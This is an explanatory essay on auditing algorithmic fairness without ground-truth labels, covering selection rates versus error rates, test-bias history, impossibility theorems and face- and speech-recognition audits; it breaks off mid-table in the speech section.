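# Fairness without ground truth: why unequal outputs across groups are not the same as unequal accuracy

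## Two measurements that are easily confused: output rates and accuracy

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems, such as those that screen job applicants or pick out benefit claims for investigation, treat some groups of people worse than others. To audit a system, researchers and regulators collect its outputs for many people and compare them across groups defined by sex, race, age or some other attribute. An output disparity is a difference between groups in how often, or in what form, the system gives an output. An accuracy gap is a difference between groups in how often the system is wrong. An auditor can measure an output disparity knowing only the outputs and who belongs to which group, but to measure an accuracy gap, the auditor must also know the right answers or assume something in their place.

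Suppose a welfare office uses a statistical model to flag claims that may be fraudulent, and the model flags 36% of the claims from group A and 18% of those from group B. The model may be less accurate for group A, but we can't tell from these rates alone, because a larger share of group A's claims may have been fraudulent. To compare accuracy, we would need to know how many of the flagged claims in each group were fraudulent, and how many fraudulent claims the model missed in each.

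Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* covered a February 2024 internal analysis by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits. The analysis found "statistically significant" disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in a system that vets payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to the article, the system selected people from some groups more than others for investigation. This is an output disparity, but the word "bias" in the headline could also mean unequal accuracy. The ministry saw no immediate concerns of unfair treatment. In its later fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the ministry considers how far a measured disparity "may represent risk of discrimination" after reviewers weigh other facts, including the size and nature of the fraud.

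### A worked example

Suppose that each group in the invented welfare office made 400 claims, and that investigators later established the truth about every one.

| | A: fraudulent | A: honest | A: all | B: fraudulent | B: honest | B: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 117 | 27 | 144 | 36 | 36 | 72 |
| Not flagged | 13 | 243 | 256 | 4 | 324 | 328 |
| All claims | 130 | 270 | 400 | 40 | 360 | 400 |

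A claim's label is the investigators' finding that it is fraudulent or honest. Researchers also call labels the ground truth. Five rates can be calculated from the table, but only one of them can be calculated without the labels.

| Rate | Definition | Group A | Group B | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the group that receives the output (here, a flag) | 144/400 = 36% | 72/400 = 18% | No |
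| Base rate | Share of the group for whom the predicted fact is true | 130/400 = 32.5% | 40/400 = 10% | Yes |
| False positive rate | Among honest claims, the share flagged | 27/270 = 10% | 36/360 = 10% | Yes |
| False negative rate | Among fraudulent claims, the share missed | 13/130 = 10% | 4/40 = 10% | Yes |
| Hit rate (precision) | Among flagged claims, the share that are fraudulent | 117/144 = 81% | 36/72 = 50% | Yes, for flagged claims only |

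Two standards of fairness build on these rates. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means equal selection rates across groups, while equalized odds means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing systems from the outside, draws the same distinction and measures a failure of demographic parity as the absolute difference between the two selection rates. Here that difference is 18 percentage points, even though equalized odds holds exactly.

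On these figures, the journalist is wrong. The model makes 40 mistakes in each group, and its flags are correct more often in group A than in group B. But the journalist could have been right with the same flags, and therefore the same selection rates of 36% and 18%. If only 40 of group A's claims had been fraudulent and the model had caught 36 of them, its other 108 flags would have fallen on honest claimants, a false positive rate of 30%.

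A short formula shows how selection rates can differ twofold while error rates match:

selection rate = (1 − false negative rate) × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

For group A this gives 0.9 × 0.325 + 0.1 × 0.675 = 0.36, and for group B 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The whole difference comes from the base rates. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) examines when a system that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity. By the formula, that happens only if the groups have equal base rates or the system flags honest and fraudulent claims at the same rate, which would make it useless for finding fraud.

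A measured accuracy gap can run in the opposite direction from the one a headline suggests. Essex Police, in England, use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. In a test by Cambridge researchers, who knew which participants were on the list, the system correctly identified about half of the people it should have. Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reported that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other ethnic groups. The "racial bias" was therefore higher accuracy for Black participants, in the form of a lower false negative rate. Matt Bland, a criminologist and co-author of the study, still thought it a concern, because a Black offender who walks past the cameras is more likely to be caught than a white one.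 Essex Police (2026) stressed that neither this study nor a second one had found that the system disproportionately misidentifies people. The Cambridge test is weak evidence on that point, because the system misidentified only six people, far too few for a precise comparison between groups.

### The same distinction in educational and employment testing

Psychologists who studied school and job tests worked through this problem half a century ago. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, start with the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which the public began to scrutinize admissions and hiring tests for possible discrimination. A test score is an output, and a difference between two groups' average scores is an output disparity. Researchers had not settled what a critic had to show beyond such a disparity before calling a test biased.

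T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, gave an early answer in *Test Bias* (1966), which defined a test as biased for a group if predictions made from it are consistently wrong for members of that group. To apply the definition, a researcher takes students with recorded scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, and later college grades, and fits a single line that predicts grades from scores for all of them. The researcher then checks whether one group's actual grades lie consistently above or below the line. If they lie above it, the test underpredicts that group's performance, and Cleary thought the word "unfair" fitted this case best. A group can have a much lower average score and still fall on the common line, in which case the test shows an output disparity without bias in this sense. The method requires the college grades, which serve as the labels.

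Cleary applied it at three racially integrated colleges. The lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly at the two colleges in the east. They did differ at the one in the southwest, where the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Cleary drew no general conclusion because the three colleges did not represent the full range. The work appeared in a journal two years later as Cleary (1968), *Test Bias*. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that larger studies afterwards also found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

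Others disputed Cleary's definition but did not return to comparing average scores. Thorndike wrote in 1971 that a judgement of fairness must rest on the inferences people make from a test "rather than on a comparison of mean scores in the two populations". He also objected that Cleary had treated later grades as a perfect measure of what the test was supposed to predict, which is the problem of faulty labels.

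In the same year Darlington put four rival definitions into one notation. Write A for group membership, R for the test score, Y for later performance, and ρ for the correlation between two of them. The definitions then say how strongly a fair test may correlate with group membership:

- Cleary's definition: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) / ρ(R,Y)
- Thorndike's definition: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y)
- no direct effect of group on score once performance is known: ρ(A,R) = ρ(A,Y) × ρ(R,Y)
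- no correlation at all: ρ(A,R) = 0

Suppose group membership correlates with later performance at 0.2, and scores correlate with performance at 0.5. A fair test may then correlate with group membership at 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, depending on which of the four definitions is used. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the translation of Cleary's definition and the third formula hold only if the variables follow a multivariate normal distribution. The last condition, a correlation of 0, is a precursor of demographic parity. It is the only one of the four that doesn't involve later performance, so it is the only one a researcher can check before anyone's performance is known. In 1976, Petersen and Novick stated the condition now called equalized odds. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Hardt, Price and Srebro, brought it into machine learning.

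The testing profession distinguishes between unequal scores and unequal accuracy. *ETS Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness* (Dorans, 2013) reviews decades of work on whether scores predict later performance equally well across groups. The profession's current *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* takes four views of fairness, and equal average scores across groups is not one of them. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026) lists the four as fair treatment of test takers, access to what the test measures, lack of measurement bias, and valid interpretation and use of scores.

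Critics asked the University of California to drop admissions tests, partly because they took racial differences in scores as a sign of bias. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), a professional body, objected. Its *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) quotes the *Standards* as saying that group differences should trigger "heightened scrutiny" for sources of bias but do not in themselves show it. NCME compared the critics to people who blame a thermometer for global warming. That comparison assumes that the test is accurate, which is the point in dispute. People trust a thermometer because someone has checked it against known temperatures, and the equivalent check on a test requires labels, as in Cleary's study. A gap in average scores cannot by itself establish whether a test is biased.

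### Three kinds of missing information

Auditors who say they lack data can mean different things. One is that they may not know the right answers. In the welfare example, every claim is either fraudulent or not, but a real office doesn't investigate most claims, so nobody knows which of those are fraudulent.

Auditors may instead lack data on people's group membership. According to *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), most institutions that run audits do so without complete demographic data, because they never collected it, people declined to provide it, or the records are inconsistent. This affects both kinds of measurement, since an auditor who cannot tell which claims came from group A can compute neither the group's selection rate nor its accuracy. Cleary had this problem. The grades that served as labels were available, but most of the colleges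 kept no record of students' race, so two people independently judged it from identification photographs, and a third settled disagreements. At one college, Cleary checked the results against a list of Black students from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and changed one student's classification.

In other cases no single right answer exists, as when a thousand people ask a chatbot for a reference letter or for advice on a career change. An auditor can still measure output disparities, such as whether letters for women are shorter than letters for men, but a false positive rate has no meaning without a correct answer. A welfare office could pay for more investigations to get more labels, but no investigation could establish which letter or advice was correct.

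Fairness without ground truth covers cases where the right answer is unknown and cases where no right answer exists. Missing data on group membership is a separate problem with its own literature.

### Why auditors compare rates anyway

Labels are often unavailable until after a decision is made. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as giving people who are equally likely to succeed in a job unequal chances of getting it. Guion also recognized that an employer can observe whether people succeed only after hiring them. The employer never gets this label for the applicants it rejects.

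In fraud detection, a label is usually a caseworker's finding, and each one takes staff time. DWP sends both high-risk claims and claims from a control group for human review, and does not tell the reviewer the risk rating or that the model generated the referral. This produces findings on some claims the model did not rate as risky, but DWP then has to monitor whether the checks delay payments to legitimate claimants.

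An audit also needs many labels. If the invented welfare office investigated 100 randomly chosen claims from group B, it could expect about ten to be fraudulent, and each one that the model had missed would move the estimated false negative rate by ten percentage points. *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (2020), by Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, explains that the variance of an estimated accuracy difference between groups falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of labels in the smaller group. Halving the typical error therefore takes about four times as many labels. They conclude that conventional estimates are unreliable unless the labelled dataset is unrealistically large.

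Selection rates can be compared without ground-truth labels. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024), which studies large language models as classifiers, uses demographic parity mainly because it can be measured directly on unlabelled data. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) lists a refinement with the same advantage, conditional demographic parity. This compares selection rates among people who share some attribute, such as applicants with the same qualification. It removes differences that the chosen attribute explains, but still does not count errors.

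Some auditors have labels but choose not to use them. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data auditors need, compares groups by statistical parity when it examines predictions of reoffending, because the recorded outcome is re-arrest and racial bias in policing has affected who gets re-arrested. For a public health system, it compares error rates. Using different measures for the two cases seems sensible, but the selection rates compared under statistical parity still don't measure accuracy, even when the available labels are bad.

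American employment law also encourages comparing output rates. In 1978, federal hiring guidelines set out the four-fifths rule, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a set of course notes for Stanford's MS&E 125, describes the rule as a screening benchmark. An employer can check it from a list of who applied and who got through. Suppose the 800 claims in the worked example were job applications and a flag meant rejection. Group A's selection rate would be 64% and group B's would be 82%. The ratio is 78%, so the screening process would miss the benchmark even though its error rates were identical in both groups.

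## What output rates reveal about accuracy, and what they leave open

The formula in the welfare example comes from splitting the people a system flags into true cases, meaning people of whom the predicted fact is true, and everyone else. It is easier to use with the true positive rate, the share of true cases that the system flags, which is 1 minus the false negative rate:

selection rate = (true positive rate × base rate) + (false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

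This identity holds for every group and every system because it counts the same people in two ways. An auditor with only the outputs knows the left-hand side but none of the three quantities on the right, so infinitely many combinations of those quantities fit the same output rate. For example, a selection rate of 30% is consistent with a flawless system in a group where 30% are true cases, and also with a system that picks 30% of people by lottery.

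Comparing two groups doesn't remove the difficulty. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) subtracts one group's identity from the other's and rearranges the result. With every difference taken as group A minus group B, the gap in selection rates is the sum of three terms:

- A's base rate × the difference in true positive rates
- (1 − A's base rate) × the difference in false positive rates
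- the difference in base rates × (B's true positive rate − B's false positive rate)

Only the top two terms involve unequal error rates. The bottom term can be large even when error rates are equal, and it grows as the system gets better at telling true cases from the rest. So improving a system equally for two groups with different base rates will widen the gap between their selection rates.

### One pair of output rates, several levels of accuracy

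If the system flags 30 of 100 people in group A and 10 of 100 in group B, at least three quite different situations fit those numbers.

| True cases in A and B | What the system does | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 | Flags every true case and nobody else | 100% | 100% |
| 10 and 10 | Flags every true case, plus 20 other people in A | 80% | 100% |
| 30 and 30 | Makes only correct flags, but misses 20 true cases in B | 100% | 80% |

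In each row, a single term of the decomposition accounts for the whole 20-point gap. When A has 30 true cases and B has 10, the gap comes from the base rates. When each group has 10, it comes from the false positive rates, which are 22% in A (20 of 90 people) and zero in B. When each group has 30, it comes from the true positive rates, which are 100% in A and 33% in B.

The harm differs too. If a flag starts a fraud investigation and each group has 10 true cases, the system investigates 20 innocent people in group A. If a flag leads to medical treatment and each group has 30 true cases, 20 sick people in group B go untreated. An auditor who sees only that the system flagged 30 people in group A and 10 in group B can't distinguish either case from a system that makes no mistakes.

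Equal output rates don't show that accuracy is equal either. Suppose each group has 100 people, 20 of whom are true cases, and the system flags 20 people in each group. In group A it flags exactly the true cases. In group B it flags 20 people who aren't true cases and misses all 20 who are, so it is wrong about 40 people. Demographic parity holds, but accuracy is 100% in group A and 60% in group B.

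That example is extreme, but *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* gives a milder one, in which an imaginary bank preselects mortgage applications. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the 2,000 young workers. The bank preselects 30% of each group and finds 70% of those in each group who would repay on time. But to preselect 600 young workers, it has to include 460 who would not repay on time, which is 26% of all the young applicants who would not. Among experienced workers, the figure is 400, or 10%. The selection rates are equal, but the false positive rate is about two and a half times as high for young workers.

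The same paper draws the identity as a graph. Once a group's selection rate and base rate are fixed, the possible pairs of true and false positive rates lie on a straight line. If two groups have equal selection rates but unequal base rates, their lines cross at one point, where the system is useless because it flags true cases and everyone else at the same rate. The paper recommends that auditors check whether base rates differ before they rely on equal selection rates.

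### What known base rates add

An auditor may know how common something is in each group without knowing which individuals it applies to. For example, health agencies publish disease rates, and a benefits office can estimate fraud rates from random inspections. If p is a group's selection rate, b is its base rate, and x is the share of the group that is both flagged and a true case, then wrong flags make up p − x of the group and missed cases make up b − x.

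The difference between those two shares is p − b, whatever x is. The auditor therefore knows how many more wrong flags there are than missed cases, or the reverse. In the invented welfare office, the model flagged 144 of group A's claims and 130 were fraudulent, so it must have wrongly flagged 14 more claims than it missed. It wrongly flagged 27 and missed 13, but 114 and 100 would have produced the same totals.

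The overall error rate is the sum of the two shares, p + b − 2x. Since x can't be larger than either p or b, the error rate is at least the distance between them. And since x can't be negative, the error rate is at most p + b. If p and b add up to more than 1, some overlap is unavoidable and the maximum is 2 − p − b instead. Altogether:

|p − b| ≤ error rate ≤ the smaller of p + b and 2 − p − b

With 30 and 10 people flagged per 100, the ranges look like this:

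| True cases in A and B | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Which group has more errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20% to 40% | 0% to 20% | A, or the two are equal |
| 30 and 10 | 0% to 60% | 0% to 20% | Unknown |
| 30 and 30 | 0% to 60% | 20% to 40% | Unknown |

Base rates sometimes show which group the system serves worse, but often they don't. For the welfare office, the error rate could be anywhere from 3.5% to 68.5% in group A and from 8% to 28% in group B. The actual error rate was 10% in both.

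The upper ends of these ranges apply only to systems that are less accurate than random selection, and an auditor may reasonably rule those out. If the flags are at least as accurate as flagging the same number of cases at random, x is at least p × b, and the maximum error rate falls to p + b − 2pb. This lowers the welfare office's upper limits to about 45% and 24%. The ranges still overlap heavily, and narrowing them much further requires at least some labelled cases.

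Epidemiologists use the same identity in the opposite direction. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* describes how to recover the true frequency of a disease from an imperfect test:

base rate = (selection rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

For group A in the welfare office, this gives (0.36 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.325, which is correct. The formula fails if healthy people are as likely to test positive as sick people, because the denominator is then zero. It also requires the test's error rates. An auditor who applied one pair of error rates to both groups would be assuming that the groups have equal error rates, which is what the audit is meant to check.

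### A minimum for the two groups' errors combined

Adding the lower limits for two groups produces a bound that needs less information. Group A's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate, and the same goes for group B. The sum of two distances is never smaller than the distance between the two differences, so

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |selection-rate gap − base-rate gap|

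where both gaps are A minus B. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a version of this to measure what it costs to force equal outputs. Under demographic parity the selection-rate gap is zero, so the two error rates must add up to at least the base-rate gap, and at least one group has an error rate of half that gap or more. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) cites this cost when it proposes equal error rates as an alternative goal, since a perfect predictor can meet that goal even if base rates differ.

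An auditor can use the bound without knowing either base rate, as long as the gap between them is known or safe to assume. Suppose a regulator has good reason to think that two groups commit fraud equally often, but no idea how often. If the system flags 30% of one and 10% of the other, the two error rates must add up to at least 20 percentage points. (Experiments that submit the same case under two different group labels make the base-rate gap zero by design, and a related bound applies to them.)

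The regulator still doesn't know which group bears the errors. If each group has 10 true cases per 100 people, the 20-point gap in flag rates may consist entirely of wrong flags in group A. If each has 30, the gap may consist entirely of missed cases in group B. If each has 20, there are at least 10 wrong flags per 100 people in A and at least 10 missed cases per 100 in B. At those minimums, accuracy is 90% in both groups, even though their errors are of opposite kinds.

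Zhao and Gordon also ran an experiment in which the output gap shrank but the accuracy gap hardly changed. They trained a neural network on records from the 1994 US census to predict which adults earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. They then added a second network that tried to guess each person's sex from the first network's internal features, and trained the first network to make those guesses fail. At the strongest setting, the gap in selection rates fell from 18.9 to 2.8 percentage points, but the gap in error rates only fell from 11.5 to 11.2 points. Their figures imply that the error rate rose from about 8% to 12% for women and from about 20% to 24% for men. An auditor who tracked only selection rates would have seen a large improvement and missed that the accuracy gap remained and that predictions had become less accurate for both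 sexes.

Zhao and Gordon attribute the persistent gap to noise in the data and to differences between the best prediction rules for men and women. They prove that equalizing the internal features helps equalize error rates if the noise and these differences are both small.

### Bounds from published totals

The bounds so far concern one or two groups. In *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026) handle many groups at once, using only each group's size, selection rate and base rate. They look for the best system that could have produced those figures, since the real system cannot be better than that one.

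Sabato and Yom-Tov define unfairness as the share of the population that the system treats differently from a common baseline. The baseline is a single false positive rate and a single false negative rate for everyone, chosen to make that share as small as possible. Unfairness is zero exactly when equalized odds holds. Suppose the baseline false positive rate is 10% and one group's is 30%. Among the people in that group who are not true cases, the measure assumes that a fraction η are always flagged and the rest face the baseline rate. Solving 0.1 × (1 − η) + η = 0.3 shows that about 22% of these people count as treated differently. Total unfairness is the average of such fractions across all groups, calculated separately for true cases and non-cases and weighted by the number of people in each.

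This definition has practical advantages over simply subtracting error rates. Subtraction gives a figure near zero for a rare disease even if doctors wrongly diagnose it twice as often in one group, and with fifty groups it leaves the auditor with more than a thousand pairs to compare. Unfairness as a share of the population is also on the same scale as the error rate, which lets Sabato and Yom-Tov combine the two in a measure they call discrepancy:

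discrepancy = β × unfairness + (1 − β) × error rate

The auditor chooses β, between 0 and 1, according to how much unfairness matters relative to error. An algorithm then searches among the error rates that satisfy the identity in every group and returns the lowest possible discrepancy. Repeating the search with different values of β shows the best available trade-offs between unfairness and error.

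A small example of theirs has two regions of equal size. In the first, 30% of people are true cases and the system flags 50%; in the second, both figures are 70%. The lowest overall error rate that fits these totals is 10%, with all the mistakes being wrong flags in the first region. If the system instead satisfies equalized odds, both regions must have a false positive rate of 35% and a false negative rate of 15%, and the overall error rate is 25%. The totals fit either system, but someone who knew that the developer had enforced equalized odds could calculate the exact error rate from them without seeing any labels.

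Sabato and Yom-Tov applied the method to searches on Microsoft's Bing. For each of 18 cancers, they counted a user as having the disease if the user had typed a phrase such as "diagnosed with" followed by its name in the first half of 2019. They had no medical records for these users, only official cancer rates for each US state. They dropped eight cancers because the number of users flagged was more than double or less than half what the official rates implied. For the other ten, they calculated the minimum unfairness to people in different states that this way of flagging users must produce. Relative to how common each cancer is, the minimum was 12% for breast cancer and 35% for stomach cancer. This means that for every 100 people with stomach cancer, at least 35 people, sick or healthy, were treated differently from the baseline.

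These minimums depend on the official rates being right for the people in question. The calculation uses cancer rates for whole states, but Bing users in a state may be younger or healthier than their neighbours. If so, some of the apparent unfairness could come from who uses Bing. The paper warns that errors in the input statistics carry over into the results.

To see how close such bounds come to the true unfairness, they built more than 800 classifiers from labeled 1990 US census data and compared people who worked in different states. For the typical linear classifier, the bound was 48% of the true unfairness. For the typical decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, it was 23%. So although a high bound is good evidence of a problem, a classifier with a low bound may still be unfair.

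The bound can be much looser with only two groups. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same true positive rate. Those two rates are the unknowns, and each group's totals give one equation. With two groups, the two equations nearly always have a solution. If both rates in that solution lie between 0% and 100%, the totals are consistent with perfect fairness and the minimum unfairness is zero, however unfair the real system may be. With fifty states, the same two rates must satisfy fifty equations, so the totals can reveal much more unfairness.

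Most disputes about discrimination, however, compare two groups, such as men and women. For a classifier that Sabato and Yom-Tov trained on the same kind of income data as Zhao and Gordon used, the true unfairness between the sexes was 5.10%, but the bound was 0.52%. The bound was above zero only because the solution to the two equations included a false positive rate of about −2%, which is impossible. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022), a follow-up that extends the method to systems with more than two possible outputs, has the same weakness and includes experiments on what happens when nearly everyone belongs to one of two groups.

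Selection rates and base rates for two groups can still be enough to rule out equalized odds. If error rates are equal, the selection-rate gap is the base-rate gap multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. That multiplier can't exceed 1, so a selection-rate gap wider than the base-rate gap proves that error rates differ. For example, Sabato and Yom-Tov's classifier of reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, flagged 51.6% of Black defendants and 28.2% of white ones, a gap of 23 percentage points, while the gap in recorded reoffending was 17 points. The lower bound on unfairness was 3.34%, and the true figure was 10.44%.

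### Why unequal base rates force some measures apart

Even when every label is known, an imperfect system must perform unequally across groups on at least one common measure of accuracy if their base rates differ. Researchers proved this during an argument over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared false positive rates and reported that, among defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, compared hit rates and replied that a high-risk rating was correct equally often for both groups.

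Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using a formula that links the two:

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − hit rate) / hit rate] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same share of correct flags and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. Suppose a system finds 80% of true cases in each of two groups, and 80% of its flags are correct in each. Each group has 1,000 people, with 500 true cases in the first and 200 in the second. In the first group, the system makes 500 flags, and 100 of them fall on the 500 people who are not true cases, a false positive rate of 20%. In the second, it makes 200 flags, and 40 of them fall on the 800 people who are not true cases, a rate of 5%.

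| Per 100 people | Higher base rate | Lower base rate |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases found | 40 | 16 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| People who are not true cases | 50 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

In a group where true cases are more common, the system makes more correct flags. If the hit rate (the share of flags that are correct) is fixed, it also makes more wrong ones, and these fall on fewer innocent people, which raises the false positive rate. The developer could lower that group's false positive rate only by changing its hit rate or false negative rate. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so at any cutoff where the hit rates matched, the false positive and false negative rates could not both match.

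Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3, 30% are true cases, and likewise for every other score
- balance for the positive class: true cases receive the same average score in both groups
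- balance for the negative class: everyone else receives the same average score in both groups

All three can hold together only if the base rates are equal or the system predicts perfectly. The proof takes a few lines. Let y be the average score of true cases and x the average score of everyone else, both the same across groups because of the two balance conditions. A group with base rate b then has an average score of by + (1 − b)x. Calibration makes that average equal to b, so

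(1 − b)x = b(1 − y)

If two groups have different values of b, the only x and y that satisfy the equation for both are x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Calibrated scores also can't satisfy demographic parity, meaning equal average scores, when base rates differ, because calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximate versions of the conditions can all be met at once only when base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. They decline to recommend which condition a developer should give up.

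Smola and Smola (2026) bring these results together in *The Pokémon Theorem*, starting from the same decomposition of the output gap as above. When base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of equal outputs, equal error rates and the same meaning in both groups. They add that passing a finite checklist of fairness criteria never certifies a system as fair, because the system will fail some further criterion whenever the two groups' data differ. That claim relies on a very demanding idea of fairness, in which any statistical difference between the groups is a violation. Many such differences would harm nobody, so the theorem is a better reason to choose criteria carefully, as Smola and Smola advise, than to give up on them.

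The impossibility results don't excuse every gap either, because the size of the difference they force depends on how far apart the base rates are. With base rates of 50% and 49%, and the same 80% figures as in the table, the false positive rates would be 20% and 19.2%. A developer whose system had false positive rates of 20% and 5% could not blame base rates that close together. To answer a complaint about unequal treatment with these theorems, the developer has to show that the base rates differ and by how much, and can't learn either fact from the selection rates.

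## Audits with labels, and what happens when the labels are wrong

An auditor who has labels can count each group's errors directly. Labels are easy to get for some tasks. Researchers who photograph volunteers know who is in each picture, and those who record speech can transcribe it. For crime, illness or tax evasion, an auditor often has only a record of something related, such as an arrest. An audit scored against that record can mislead even if the auditor counts carefully.

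### Face recognition

The best-known early audit of this kind is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. It tested three commercial products that classify people by gender, using photos of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The highest error rate among the three products was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Those products are long out of date, and classifying gender is a different task from recognizing who someone is.

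Face recognition software scores how similar two faces are and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. It can miss a match between two photos of the same person (a false negative) or match photos of two different people (a false positive). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures both errors in algorithms that developers submit. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* describes the test for false positives, which compares portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, using one threshold per algorithm for everyone. The two errors have different causes. Poor lighting of dark skin, or a camera at the wrong angle for a very tall person, can cause false negatives. False positive rates differ between groups even when the photos are excellent, so better cameras won't remove that gap.

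In 2019, NIST found more false matches for African American women when algorithms searched 1.6 million US police mugshots. Some algorithms did not show this pattern, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

In the more recent *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, evaluates the Cognitec software that UK police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and about 180,000 police custody photos, split evenly by sex and among Asian, Black and white people. The database contained another photo of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, so any match in those 3,914 was false.

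| Group | Correctly identified (threshold 0.9) | Searches with a false match (threshold 0.8) | Searches with a false match (threshold 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97.9% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| White | 91.3% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |

At a setting of 0.9, the software made no false matches, so the accuracy gap consisted entirely of misses. At 0.8, it correctly identified about 99% of people in every ethnic group, but almost all the false matches were of Asian and Black people. The size of the gap and the kind of error behind it therefore depend on a setting the police can change.

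The gap also depends on the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photos to test the algorithm chosen for a new Home Office service. The algorithm made no errors for any group across a wide range of thresholds. But most of the volunteers' photos were clear and well posed, so this result is weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform on blurred security footage.

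The Cognitec test also shows that output counts can mislead about accuracy. A false match in these searches harms the person in the database, who may become a suspect. When the laboratory ran the same number of searches for each group at a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong candidates and white men 4%. When it reweighted the searches to reflect the demographics of people police arrest, the shares became 9% and 29%. Someone who counted only the wrongly listed people would conclude that the software worked worst for white men, although its error rates had not changed.

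Live cameras are harder to test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage of volunteers making nearly 4,000 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, the software identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three people triggered all seven false alerts. The laboratory considers the software equitable at this setting, but seven alerts are too few to show that groups have equal false positive rates. At a threshold of 50, there were 21 false alerts, and the differences in false positive rates between groups were statistically significant. The rate was 2.67% for Black women and zero for white people.

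Those rates come from a watchlist of 180,000 faces, and the laboratory expects false alerts to fall in proportion to the list's length. With 18,000 faces, the rate for Black women at a threshold of 50 would be about 1 in 375, which exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000 in police guidance, and the laboratory calls the software inequitable. With 1,800 faces, the rate would be about 1 in 3,750, and the laboratory calls the software equitable. The relative gap between groups is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on how much harm the errors do.

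The software can also perform much worse in the street than on recorded footage. In the Cambridge test for Essex Police, it found only about half of the people on the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* notes that the test used the same threshold of 55. Four of the six people misidentified were Black, according to Liberty Investigates, although Black people made up only a quarter of the participants. If errors fell on participants at random, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. This is a reason to run a larger test, and it casts some doubt on the force's reassurances about misidentification.

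### Speech recognition

To audit speech recognition, researchers compare the software's transcript with one made by a person. The word error rate is the number of words the software replaced, left out or inserted, divided by the number of words in the human transcript. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

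*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports newer figures for four groups of speakers in the Pacific Northwest:

| System | African American | Chicano | Yakama | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
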